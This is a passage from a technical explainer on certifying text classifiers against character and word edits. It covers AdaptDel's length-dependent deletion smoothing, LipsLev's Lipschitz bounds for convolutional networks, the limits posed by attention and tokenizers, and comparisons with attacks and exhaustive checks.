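The minimum rate prevents short texts from having a radius of 0. Without it, the 50-word text would have a rate of 54% and a ceiling of 1, and a 23-word text would have no words deleted.

### Why the old proof is not enough

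The smoothed classifier applies this rule to whatever text it receives, so an attacker who inserts ten words into a long article also raises its deletion rate. The copies of the original and altered texts then differ because both the words and the rates differ. The fixed-rate proof accounts only for the difference in words.

The same problem arises with images. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) constructed a case in which an earlier method gave a wrong radius because it chose the noise level separately for each input but kept the standard certificate. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the standard certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region. The same reasoning applies to short texts under AdaptDel. With a mean length of 230 words, every text within six edits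 of a 200-word message has a deletion rate of 90%, so the old formula still applies. It also applies to substitutions in texts of any length, because they don't change the rate. The new proof is needed for insertions and deletions in texts near or above the average length.

### Matched patterns at two different rates

The new proof starts from the same pairs of deletion patterns, which leave identical copies of the received text x and a possible original x′. Write ψ and ψ′ for the two deletion rates. If a pattern for x keeps j words, its partner's probability is larger or smaller by the factor

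(ψ′^|x′| / ψ^|x|) · ρ^j, where ρ = ψ(1 − ψ′) / (ψ′(1 − ψ)).

This factor depends on j unless the rates are equal. Suppose x has 1,000 words, x′ has 1,020, and k is 23. If a pattern keeps 10 words, its partner is 0.82 times as probable as the pattern itself. If it keeps 40 words, the factor falls to 0.45.

The vote share μ is therefore no longer enough to calculate how many votes carry over to x′. The predicted class could lose much more of its share on x′ if its votes came mostly from copies with many words than if they came mostly from copies with few. The certifier has only the total share, so the proof assumes the worst case.

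### The worst case as a knapsack problem

Let L again be the length of the longest common subsequence. As before, the patterns with partners must supply at least

W = μ − 1 + ψ^(|x| − L)

of the predicted class's vote share on x. The question is how small their contribution on x′ could be.

Huang and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, in which one chooses items to reach a required weight at the lowest total value. Each deletion pattern is an item whose weight is its probability on x and whose value is its partner's probability on x′. Patterns that keep the same number of words have the same weight and value, so one only needs to decide how many to take from each group.

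A greedy procedure solves this minimisation. If x′ is longer and has a higher deletion rate, the procedure first takes the patterns that keep the most words, because those lose the most probability on x′. If x′ has a lower rate, it starts with the patterns that keep the fewest. It continues until the total weight reaches W, rounding down at the last group. This can only lower the result, so the bound remains valid. The total value is the guaranteed vote share on x′. A similar calculation that maximises the value gives an upper limit on the runner-up's share.

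When the rates are equal, the order no longer matters, and the result equals the old bound except for rounding, which typically changes it by less than one part in ten million.

### Raising the radius until a check fails

These bounds depend only on the vote shares, the lengths of the two texts and L. This is why the certifier can try each radius r in turn and check only the ways to divide r edits among the three kinds, without listing the neighbours. Counting the edits from x to x′, each division gives

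|x′| = |x| + n_ins − n_del and L = |x| − n_sub − n_del.

The certifier then calculates the lower limit for the predicted class and the upper limit for the runner-up. The search stops at the first division where the lower limit does not exceed the upper limit, and the certified radius is the last r at which every division passed. The printed pseudocode returns the radius that failed, but the accompanying text makes clear that it should return the previous one. The certificate holds with the same confidence as the two vote bounds.

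For the 1,000-word text, if the bounds on the two classes' shares are 99% and 1%, this search gives a radius of 28, compared with 6 for a fixed deletion rate of 90%.

Substitutions may not be the worst case when an insertion or deletion also changes the deletion rate, so the certifier has to check every way of dividing the edit budget among the three operations. This is practical only because the rate depends on length alone. If it depended on the words themselves, the certifier would have to check each neighbouring text separately, and even a short news item has trillions of neighbours within two edits.

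### Calibrating the number of words to keep

AdaptDel+ replaces the single k with a separate value for each range of lengths. Spam-assassin has four ranges and Yelp has 17. The calibration works as follows:

1. Train the base classifier on texts shortened at random rates between 70% and 99%, since the final rates are not yet known.
2. Draw a sample of training texts from each range, 50 for Spam-assassin and 200 for the other datasets.
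3. Try different values of k and, for each, find the largest radius at which certified accuracy on the sample is still at least 75% (40% for Yelp).
4. Keep the k with the largest such radius, using certified accuracy to break ties.

The search limits the number of trials by repeatedly narrowing an interval of candidate values, assuming that the results have a single peak. Each trial computes the certificate from only 256 copies per text, so chance can affect the choice of k. The chosen k does not always rise with length. The calibration took 8 to 12 hours per dataset on one graphics card, but it happens only once.

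Because k changes abruptly between ranges, one inserted word can move a text into a range with a quite different deletion rate. The certificate remains valid because the algorithm uses each neighbour's actual rate, but texts near a boundary may get a smaller radius. The calibration does not account for this because each trial applies one k to all lengths.

### What the two methods certify

Huang and colleagues compared both methods with a fixed deletion rate of 90% on four datasets. Only Yelp is new here, and on it the classifier sorts reviews into five ratings. A misclassified text counts as having a radius of 0. The last column gives the base-10 logarithm of the median certified cardinality.

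| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Mean radius | Log of cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Fixed 90% | 58.57% | 0.75 | 7.16 |
| Yelp | AdaptDel | 56.98% | 0.99 | 6.89 |
| Yelp | AdaptDel+ | 56.22% | 0.77 | 6.78 |
| IMDB | Fixed 90% | 88.26% | 2.35 | 14.49 |
| IMDB | AdaptDel | 87.99% | 2.86 | 14.77 |
| IMDB | AdaptDel+ | 88.06% | 2.77 | 14.01 |
| Spam-assassin | Fixed 90% | 97.81% | 5.03 | 38.66 |
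| Spam-assassin | AdaptDel | 97.73% | 6.25 | 38.79 |
| Spam-assassin | AdaptDel+ | 96.93% | 12.35 | 72.74 |
| LUN | Fixed 90% | 98.20% | 4.94 | 37.68 |
| LUN | AdaptDel | 97.88% | 5.65 | 38.90 |
| LUN | AdaptDel+ | 95.09% | 10.69 | 66.90 |

The original table labels the IMDB rows "SpamAssassin" and the SpamAssassin rows "Yelp", but the accuracies show which dataset each row belongs to. The Yelp figures are for the upper quartile because the median is zero, and they correspond to a radius of one word. The paper says they are for the first quartile, but that would also be zero.

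Huang and colleagues report that mean radius rises by over 50% on average. Most of that increase comes from AdaptDel+, whose mean radius is 71% larger than with a fixed deletion rate, averaged over the four datasets, compared with 23% for plain AdaptDel. AdaptDel+ gains most on Spam-assassin and LUN, where its mean radius more than doubles. On Yelp its mean radius hardly changes, and accuracy there is already more than ten points below the unprotected model's 69.25%.

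Plain AdaptDel barely changes the median cardinality on any dataset. It raises the deletion rate only for texts longer than average, and the median text is either shorter than average or not much longer.

### Thirty orders of magnitude, or about five words

The abstract of *AdaptDel* reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in median cardinality. In the paper's table, AdaptDel+ improves it by about 34 orders on Spam-assassin and 29 on LUN.

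Such factors are less impressive when converted into words, because an extra edit can go almost anywhere in the text and introduce any word in the vocabulary. *Unary Words Have the Smallest Levenshtein k-Neighbourhoods*, by Charalampopoulos, Pissis and colleagues (2020), gives the lower bound behind these counts. For a text of 228 words, the Spam-assassin average, raising the radius from 6 to 7 multiplies this bound by about 1.9 million, or more than six orders of magnitude. Thirty-four orders therefore correspond to between five and six extra words, which roughly doubles the radius. This is a real improvement, but the factor is so large mostly because the vocabulary is large.

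Most of the gain also comes from deleting more words rather than from matching the rate to the length. The next table compares AdaptDel+ with two simpler choices: a fixed rate of 95%, which Huang and colleagues tested in *CERT-ED*, and plain AdaptDel with its minimum rate raised to 95%.

| Method | Spam-assassin: accuracy | Spam-assassin: log of cardinality | LUN: accuracy | LUN: log of cardinality |
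|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 95% | 97.81% | 67.04 | 96.11% | 61.44 |
| AdaptDel, minimum 95% | 97.69% | 69.84 | 96.19% | 65.74 |
| AdaptDel+ | 96.93% | 72.74 | 95.09% | 66.90 |

On Spam-assassin, the higher fixed rate alone accounts for 28 of the 34 orders of magnitude and does not reduce accuracy. AdaptDel+ increases the median radius by about one more word on each dataset and loses about one point of accuracy. A fixed rate of 90% was therefore a weak baseline for these two datasets. But medians understate the benefit for the longest texts, where AdaptDel raises the deletion rate most.

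### Short texts gain little

Huang and colleagues divided the test texts into quarters by length. On Yelp and IMDB, the gains were clearest in the longest quarter. Results for shorter texts were mixed. On Spam-assassin, AdaptDel+ did better than the fixed rate at all lengths, but on LUN it did worse in the shortest quarter, possibly because the calibration is unstable.

Under plain AdaptDel's rule, a text of average length or less keeps the old 90% deletion rate and the old maximum radius of 6. The method therefore solves only half of the original problem, since the six-word headline is still deleted entirely in 53% of copies. No deletion rate gives a short text both readable copies and a large radius. The 60% rate that the slides suggest for short texts would leave the headline empty in only 5% of copies, but the largest possible radius at that rate is 1.

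### Larger radii did not help against known attacks

Huang and colleagues also attacked AdaptDel, fixed-rate deletion and masking, using 200 texts from each of three datasets. On IMDB, AdaptDel still classified 66.0% of texts correctly after the BAE-I insertion attack, compared with 69.0% for fixed-rate deletion and 68.0% for masking. After the Clare attack, the figures were 66.5%, 67.5% and 68.0%, in the same order. With only 200 texts, differences this small could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues point out that AdaptDel chooses its deletion rates for worst-case proofs, and that these rates may not help against particular attacks.

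These tests limited every attack to 3,000 queries, with up to two hours per text. In the *CERT-ED* tests, masking had a 10.8-point lead against BAE-I on IMDB. That lead disappeared under the 3,000-query limit, which supports the explanation that it came from the number of queries.

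## Bounding the effect of one edit on a character-level network

The second way to certify a classifier is to bound how much one edit can change the margin, the predicted class's lead over a rival. LipsLev, the version by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, counts edits in characters.

Write g(x) for the margin on a text x. The method needs a number G that satisfies

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G · d(x, x′)

for every pair of texts, where d is the Levenshtein distance. The certified radius is then floor(g(x)/G), or one less if the division comes out exact, because the margin could then fall to zero and produce a tie. With several rivals, the smallest result counts.

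The hard part is finding G. No amount of testing can supply it, because it has to hold for texts of every length.

### The network and its layers

The network processes a text in five steps:

1. An embedding table replaces each character with a fixed vector, a short list of numbers.
2. A convolution slides a window of q positions along the text. It has one matrix for each slot in the window, K₁ to K_q, called the slices of its kernel. The output for the window that starts at position t is K₁x_t + K₂x_(t+1) + … + K_q x_(t+q−1).
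3. A function called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat.
4. The network adds up the vectors from all positions, so a text of any length ends up as one vector of fixed size.
5. Each class has a vector of output weights. Its score is the dot product of those weights with the sum.

If each step can stretch distances by at most a known factor, the whole network can stretch them by at most the product of the factors. This requires a distance at every step, but Levenshtein distance works only at the first. After the embedding, the sequence consists of real vectors, and Levenshtein distance depends only on whether two vectors are identical, so changing a vector by 0.001 counts as a full edit, just as changing it by 1,000 does. A small number of changed vectors therefore does not limit how much the scores can change.

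### A distance for sequences of vectors

Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a distance from research on time series. Chen and Ng (2004), in *On The Marriage of Lp-norms and Edit Distance*, introduced edit distance with real penalty (ERP) to compare series that may be stretched or shifted in time. It follows the same recursion as Levenshtein distance, but the price of an edit depends on the numbers involved. With a and b for the first elements of the two sequences and S and T for the rest, the rule is

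ERP(aS, bT) = min{ ‖a − b‖ + ERP(S, T), ‖a‖ + ERP(S, bT), ‖b‖ + ERP(aS, T) }.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of a vector's size. Replacing a with b adds the size of their difference to the total. Inserting or deleting an element adds that element's size, as does each element left over when one sequence runs out.

Chen and Ng give the example of [1, 2] and [2, 3, 3]. Matching 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 adds 1 each to the distance, and inserting the last 3 adds 3, for a total of 5. No other match gives a smaller distance, because the sequences sum to 3 and 8, and changing a sum by 5 adds at least 5 to the distance.

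ERP obeys the triangle inequality, so going from one sequence to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Chen and Ng show that some earlier distances for time series violate it. Without the triangle inequality, a bound for one edit would not give a bound for several.

A network can represent each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the place reserved for that character and 0 everywhere else. With this representation, ERP equals Levenshtein distance on the raw text if it measures vectors by the maximum norm, which is the largest entry, ignoring signs. Every one-hot vector then has size 1, and so does the difference between any two distinct ones, so each insertion, deletion or substitution counts as exactly 1. Under the ordinary Euclidean norm, a substitution would count as √2.

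### One factor per layer

The main theorem of Abad Rocamora and colleagues gives G as a product of three kinds of factor.

**Embedding.** In a shortest list of edits between two texts, each substitution counts after embedding as the size of the difference between two character vectors, and each insertion or deletion counts as the size of one vector. The factor is therefore the largest of all these sizes. It must cover both kinds of size because two vectors that point in opposite directions are further apart than either is long.

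**Convolution.** The norm of a slice is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A vector in the middle of the sequence appears in q windows, once in each slot. If it changes by δ, the outputs of those windows change by at most ‖K₁‖δ, ‖K₂‖δ and so on, so the total change is at most δ times the sum of the slices' norms. Each convolution layer contributes its own sum as a factor in the bound.

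**ReLU and the sum** both have a factor of 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which never moves two numbers further apart. It also leaves zero unchanged, so insertions and deletions do not add more to the ERP distance either. The sums of two sequences differ by no more than their ERP distance, as in the example of 3 and 8.

**Output.** The margin is the dot product of the summed vector with w, the difference between the two classes' output weights. If the summed vector changes by v, the margin changes by at most the norm of v times the dual norm of w, by the definition of the dual norm. For the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w, because every entry of v could have the maximum magnitude and the least favourable sign. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

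### The convolution factor is too small for some insertions

The reasoning for the convolution holds when the attacker only substitutes characters, because every window then keeps its place, but it can fail for insertions and deletions. In ERP, inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the distance, so [1, 2] and [1, 0, 2] are at distance 0. But the zero separates the 1 from the 2. A convolution with a window of two and both slices equal to 1 therefore maps the first sequence to [3] and the second to [1, 2], which are at distance 2. Since the inputs are at distance 0, no finite multiple of the input distance can bound the output distance.

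Character vectors are usually not zero, so this alone does not refute the theorem for texts, but an example with a slightly longer window does. Let "a" have the embedding 1/2 and "b" the embedding −1/2, so the embedding factor is 1. Let the window cover five characters, with slices 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and let w be 1. The theorem gives G = 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

In the text "ababbaba", the first and last characters of every window differ, so each window outputs 0. Inserting an "a" in the middle gives "ababababa". Three of its five windows begin and end with "a", and each of them outputs 1. This one insertion moves the margin by 3, although the theorem allows at most 2. Padding the ends with zeros does not help, because it adds the same amount before and after the edit.

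The insertion shifts one half of the text relative to the other, so every window that spans the insertion point contains a new combination of characters. With longer windows of the same kind, the change keeps growing while G stays at 2.

For a network with one convolution layer, a larger factor repairs the proof. Pick one slot m in the window. Set aside the new window that has the inserted character in slot m, and count its whole output as change. Pair every other new window with an old one that agrees with it on one side of the insertion, and count only the slots that differ. Adding this up gives the factor

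(1 + |1 − m|)·‖K₁‖ + (1 + |2 − m|)·‖K₂‖ + … + (1 + |q − m|)·‖K_q‖.

A slot near the middle usually gives the smallest result. If all slices have the same norm, the repaired factor is 2.2 times the original for a window of five and 3.5 times for a window of ten, and certified radii shrink accordingly. Networks with several convolution layers would need a longer argument.

The original constant is still valid against substitutions for any number of layers, but a radius computed from it has no general proof for insertions and deletions. The published radii may still be correct. A trained network may never react as strongly as the example, and in the exhaustive check on AG-News, far more items withstood every single edit than the method certified. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the guarantee for all three kinds of edit, but a user who needs a proof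 should not rely on it in that form.

### From weights to a radius

A toy network with a window of two characters illustrates the calculation. Its alphabet has three characters, and each embedding is a single number: 1 for "a", 2 for "b" and −1 for "c". The convolution has two filters. The first adds the two numbers in the window, and the second subtracts the right number from the left. The network applies ReLU to each filter's outputs and sums them over all windows. The first filter's total is the score of class 1, and the second filter's total is the score of class 2.

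With the maximum norm, the factors are as follows.

| Step | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Largest size is 2; largest difference is 2 − (−1) = 3 | 3 |
| Convolution | Slices (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have norm 1 | 2 |
| Output | (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1); absolute values add up to 2 | 2 |
| G | 3 × 2 × 2 | 12 |

Suppose the input is eleven "a"s, which gives ten windows. The first filter outputs 2 in each window and the second outputs 0, so class 1 wins by 20 to 0. Since 20/12 is about 1.7, the certified radius is 1.

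The network is small enough to check by hand. No single edit to any text made of these characters moves the margin by more than 9, so G = 12 is valid here despite the general problem with insertions. The most damaging edit to this text replaces an interior "a" with "c", which lowers the margin by 6. Three such edits leave the margin at 2 and a fourth makes it negative, so the true radius is 3, whereas the method proves a radius of 1.

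Part of the loss comes from multiplying worst cases that cannot occur together. The edit that moves the margin by 9 replaces the middle character of "bbb" with "c", which lowers the first filter's total by 6 and raises the second's by 3. The bound is calculated with a fall of 6 and a rise of 6. More layers make this worse. If each of three factors were 1.5 times too large, G would be about 3.4 times too large.

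The rest of the loss comes from using the same constant for every text. An edit can move the margin by 9 only if it replaces a "b" or turns a "c" into a "b" between two others, and this input allows neither. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recover some of this loss by refining the embedding factor. A shortest list of edits only substitutes characters of the original input, so the certifier can ignore the difference between two characters that are both absent from that input, although inserted characters can still be anything.

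For the eleven "a"s, the largest possible insertion and the largest substitution, from "a" to "c", both have size 2. The embedding factor therefore falls from 3 to 2 and G from 12 to 8, which raises the certified radius to 2. The refinement adds almost no computation, but it helps little if the input contains a character with an extreme embedding, as a long text probably will.

The margin is a sum over positions, so it can grow with the length of the text, while G does not depend on length. Longer texts can therefore have larger radii if the evidence for the class is spread throughout them. Training matters more than length, because a network trained without regard to G is likely to have a G far larger than its margins.

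### Why the proof stops short of transformers

In their slides, Abad Rocamora and colleagues list tokenizers, self-attention and larger models as open challenges. Self-attention, which transformers use, computes the output at each position in the text as a weighted average of vectors from all positions. The weights depend exponentially on dot products between the vectors.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. They consider a position whose vector is zero. All its dot products are zero, so it gives every position the same weight and outputs the plain average. A slight change to that vector makes the weights unequal, and the output changes faster the further apart the other vectors are.

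In the simplest case, where each vector is a single number and there are no extra weights, the sequence [0, 100, −100] gives an output of 0 at the first position. Changing the first number to 0.01 raises that output to about 57.5. If the other two numbers are 1,000 and −1,000, changing the first from 0 to 0.001 raises the output to about 575.

This result is a limited obstacle because a vocabulary is finite, so its embeddings are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers the restriction to bounded inputs insignificant in practice for this reason. On bounded inputs, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that the Lipschitz constant of attention is finite and grows at most in proportion to the square root of the sequence length. Other work changes the network. Kim and colleagues replace the dot products with distances between vectors, which gives a finite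 constant even for unbounded inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) keeps dot products but scales them so that attention has a constant of 1 when its input vectors have length 1.

All of these bounds compare two sequences of the same length, position by position. An insertion changes the length, which ERP allows for, but ERP does not fit attention well. An attention head that weights all positions equally turns [1, 1, 1, 1] into four 1s. Inserting a zero gives an input at ERP distance zero from the original, but the average drops to 0.8 and the output becomes five copies of 0.8, at a distance of 1.6. The insertion changes the output at every position, whereas in a convolution an edit can affect only the windows around it. Many transformers also add a position vector to each element, and an insertion changes that vector for every element after it.

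A proof for transformers would therefore need a different distance or another way to track an edit through the layers. Nobody seems to have published such a proof by late 2026. That October, Brau and colleagues still described the work of Abad Rocamora and colleagues as a first step.

### The tokenizer comes first

For most language models, a tokenizer first groups characters into tokens, which are often parts of words. Editing one character can change several tokens, so a certificate for character edits would need a limit on how many tokens one edit can change.

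A certificate needs a limit on the worst-case effect of an edit, which measurements of typical behaviour do not provide. For example, *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared random noise in characters and in words for five tokenizers. At a noise level of 0.1, character noise changed the token sequence by 66% to 86% of its length, compared with 9% to 11% for word noise. Much of the difference may reflect the number of edits, since a text has several times as many characters as words.

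Byte-pair encoding is a common method that builds tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces according to a ranked list of rules. In *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, Nidhögg (2026) works out the worst-case effect of editing one character. If the list has m rules, and each rule that produces a piece comes before the rules that use it, the edit changes the token sequence by at most (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 token edits. The list of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, meets this condition.

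The bound is finite but far too large to use. For GPT-2, which has 50,000 merge rules, it allows about 1.25 billion token edits for one character edit. The worst case for GPT-2's own list could be much smaller, but a better general formula would not help much, because Nidhögg also shows that some lists of that size have a worst case of at least 250 million token edits.

An edit can move every token boundary and still change only a few tokens. Suppose the only rule merges two "a"s. Then "aaaa" becomes two "aa" tokens, and "aaaaa" becomes two "aa" tokens followed by an "a". Adding an "a" at the front shifts every boundary in the original text but adds only one token to the sequence. Without the condition on the order of the rules, the number of changed tokens may have no limit. Nidhögg gives a list of six rules under which adding one "b" to the start of "aabbaabb…" changes every token, however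 long the text is.

These results leave out the pre-tokenizer, which splits the text into pieces before any merging starts. *TokTier* (2026), a study of how to reuse tokens when a text grows, found that pre-tokenizer rules for digits and spaces can let an addition change tokens any distance away. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. It divides "123456789" into 123, 456 and 789, but adding a 0 in front changes the groups to 012, 345, 678 and 9, and none of the original tokens remains. The longer the number, the more tokens a single inserted digit can change, so such a tokenizer has no finite Lipschitz constant in edit distance. A model that reads characters or bytes directly avoids this problem.

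## Training the character-level network and what it certifies

The certified radius is the margin divided by G, an upper bound on how far one edit can move the margin. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a network in the usual way on SST-2, a collection of short passages from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Its G was about 129 under the Euclidean norm. The network classified 87.2% of 1,000 validation texts correctly, but its margins were far too small to certify any of them against even one edit.

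### Why ordinary training leaves nothing to certify

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to minimise cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss on a text is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's lead. A lead of 5 gives a loss of 0.0067 and a lead of 10 gives 0.000045, so raising the lead further to 129 barely reduces the loss.

Ordinary training does not keep G small either. Doubling the output weights doubles every margin, which lowers the loss on texts the network already classifies correctly. But it also doubles G, so the certified radii stay the same.

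Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore build the limit into the network. Throughout training, they divide each layer's output by that layer's factor in G, which brings G down to 1. A margin of 3.4 then certifies three edits.

During training, the division stops the network from raising its margins simply by enlarging its weights, so it has to learn patterns that keep the correct class ahead after several edits. Dividing a finished network in this way would achieve nothing, because its margins would shrink by the same factor as G.

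With more than two classes, the output layer has a different factor for each pair of classes, and the division uses the largest. For the other pairs, G is below 1, so the certifier can use that smaller value. After training, the user can fold the divisions into the weights so they don't slow the network down.

This training greatly reduces accuracy. On the same validation texts, the network's clean accuracy was 66.6% and its certified accuracy at one edit was 7.2%.

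### Why a penalty on G works badly

One could instead leave the layers alone and add a penalty λG to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried three values of λ and got these results on SST-2 under the Euclidean norm.

| Training | G | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 129.1 | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.001 | 37.7 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
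| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 8.8 | 81.6% | 0.1% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 57.5% | 34.1% |
| Division by each layer's factor | 1.0 | 66.6% | 7.2% |

A weak penalty reduces G but not by enough, partly because smaller weights also shrink the margins. Under a strong penalty, the easiest way to reduce the training loss is to stop responding to the text. A classifier that always gives the more common label would be right on 55.7% of these texts and would certify all of them at any radius. The network with λ = 0.1 is close to such a classifier, so its certified accuracy of 34.1% has little value.

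The strengths are a factor of ten apart, and a value between 0.01 and 0.1 might do better. Division has the advantage of needing no search over strengths.

### Three methods for comparison

An exhaustive check needs a list of every text one edit away. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple way to make one. A marker goes before, between and after the characters, so "hello" becomes a row of 11 slots. Each neighbour comes from replacing the content of one slot with a letter or a marker, then removing all the markers. Writing a letter over a marker inserts it, and writing a marker over a letter deletes that letter. With 26 letters, this produces 27 × 11 = 297 strings, of which 280 are distinct neighbours of "hello".

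The same work introduced the Charmer attack, which searches for damaging edits without trying every possible one. Charmer writes a space into each slot in turn and measures how much the margin falls. It then tries every character in the most sensitive slots, keeps the most damaging edit and starts again from the altered text. On AG-News, it changed the answer of a BERT model with no certified defence in 98.51% of attempts, using 3.68 edits on average. But it can miss two edits that work only together.

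The third method, interval bound propagation, is an older way to issue certificates. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019), by a different team from *RS-Del*, used it against typing errors and synonym substitutions. The method computes a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network. It calculates a layer's lowest possible output from the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The prediction is safe if the correct class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class.

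These limits are conservative because they combine worst cases from different edits. If one edit can lower the first number by 3 and another can lower the second by 3, the method assumes that a single edit could do both.

For substitutions, the method can cover several edits by scaling up the range for one, because each substitution changes only the vector at its own position. This doesn't work for insertions, because an insertion shifts every later vector. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had to run every one-edit neighbour through the network up to the sum over positions, then compute bounds on that sum. This works only for one edit and takes as long as the exhaustive check, even though the exhaustive check gives an exact answer.

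### What the networks certified

The main test used networks with a single convolution layer, whose window was five characters for SST-2 and ten for the other datasets. The researchers trained three networks for each dataset and norm, and averaged the results over the first 1,000 test texts. For Fake-News, a collection of reliable and unreliable news articles, they used only 50 texts because the exhaustive check took 16 to 20 minutes per article.

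In the table, the exhaustive check gives the true robust share at one edit, and the Charmer attack gives an upper limit on that share at two edits. The "sum" norm adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries.

| Dataset | Norm | Clean accuracy | Exhaustive, 1 edit | Interval, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | Charmer, 2 edits | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | Maximum | 65.23% | 47.87% | 27.77% | 32.33% | 32.97% | 11.60% |
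| AG-News | Sum | 69.63% | 54.43% | 18.93% | 34.50% | 37.77% | 12.53% |
| AG-News | Euclidean | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | Maximum | 63.95% | 39.68% | 33.94% | 14.68% | 19.92% | 0.99% |
| SST-2 | Sum | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| SST-2 | Euclidean | 69.95% | 48.78% | 16.06% | 14.57% | 30.70% | 0.73% |
| IMDB | Maximum | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
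| IMDB | Sum | 69.57% | 61.00% | 47.30% | 28.73% | 52.20% | 6.80% |
| IMDB | Euclidean | 60.60% | 46.73% | 37.57% | 8.67% | 35.10% | 0.87% |
| Fake-News | Maximum | 100.00% | 86.67% | 85.33% | 85.33% | 76.00% | 68.67% |
| Fake-News | Sum | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |
| Fake-News | Euclidean | 98.00% | 88.67% | 87.33% | 87.33% | 78.00% | 71.33% |

At one edit, the gap between the exhaustive check and LipsLev comes from slack in the bound. The gap is larger on SST-2 and IMDB than on AG-News, and almost zero on Fake-News.

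LipsLev certifies more than the interval method on AG-News and the same share on Fake-News, but the interval method certifies more on SST-2 and IMDB under every norm. The interval method computes its bounds from the actual neighbours of the text, whereas LipsLev relies on a constant that has to hold almost everywhere. The comparison understates the interval method because these networks were not trained for it. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found that the method certifies very little without such training. With it, their AG-News network had a clean accuracy of 87.6%, and an exhaustive check found that 87.1% of items were classified correctly under up to two typing errors. However, they allowed only substitutions by a nearby key, which gave at most 722 one-edit variants per item. Allowing all the edits counted here raises that maximum to 85,686, which makes this kind of training impractical.

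LipsLev's advantage is speed. With the Euclidean norm on AG-News, it took 0.0097 seconds per item, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check and 32 for the interval method. On Fake-News it took 0.0089 seconds, compared with 1,224 and 1,466 seconds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put the speedup at four to seven orders of magnitude, but their times give about three to five.

To be useful, a certified classifier should do better than one that always gives the same answer. On AG-News, which has four equally common topics, that constant classifier would certify 25% at every radius. LipsLev exceeds 25% at one edit but not at two. On SST-2, where about half the test sentences have each label, the constant classifier would certify about 50%, and LipsLev falls well short of that even at one edit.

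The IMDB figures need extra caution because the first 1,000 test reviews were probably nearly all from one class. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied random deletion to the networks trained under the maximum norm, accuracy on IMDB fell to 6.90%, while guessing on a balanced sample would give about 50%. A widely used copy of the dataset also lists all its negative reviews first. On a sample of nearly all negative reviews, a network biased towards "negative" would look more accurate and more robust than it is.

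### Up to ten edits on Fake-News

LipsLev is fast enough to certify many more Fake-News articles at larger radii. On 1,000 articles, the sum-norm networks had 95.90% clean accuracy and the following certified accuracy.

| Edits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 88.93% | 75.97% | 56.33% | 38.50% | 24.13% | 15.83% | 11.30% | 7.47% | 5.50% | 4.27% |

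The other two norms gave similar results. The two labels are about equally common in this dataset, so for up to three edits the networks beat a classifier that always predicts the same label.

All these figures use the published convolution factor. The repaired factor is 3.5 times larger here if all slices have the same norm. With it, an article would need a margin of more than 3.5 to be certified against one edit. Certified accuracy would fall from 88.93% to somewhere between 38.50% and 56.33% at one edit, and would be 11.30% at two. On AG-News, it would be less than 13.93% at one edit. Unequal slices would change these estimates, and training with the repaired factor might recover some of the lost accuracy.

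### Longer texts and deeper networks

Longer texts are easier to certify. In the Euclidean-norm networks, AG-News items certified at one edit averaged 258.9 characters, compared with 228.0 for the rest. On SST-2 the averages were 126.8 and 98.3. The exhaustive check showed the same pattern on AG-News, with averages of 248.4 and 221.4 characters, so longer texts are actually more robust, not just easier to certify with the bound.

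Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character usually matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The network's structure also helps with longer texts, because the margin adds up over positions. Length may also explain why certified accuracy on SST-2 was 7.2% in validation but 14.57% in the main test, because the validation texts came from the training set, which consists largely of short phrases.

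Longer texts are not always easier to certify. IMDB reviews are several times longer than AG-News items, but LipsLev certified a smaller share of the reviews. A review often mixes praise with criticism, and the two partly cancel in the sum.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks with one to four convolution layers on AG-News and SST-2, and both clean and certified accuracy fell as the number of layers grew. The decline was smallest with the Euclidean norm, which they recommend partly for that reason. They suspect that the training signal weakens as it passes back through the layers, but they leave the problem open. Loose factors could have a similar effect, because each added layer divides the margin by another such factor and shrinks it more than necessary.

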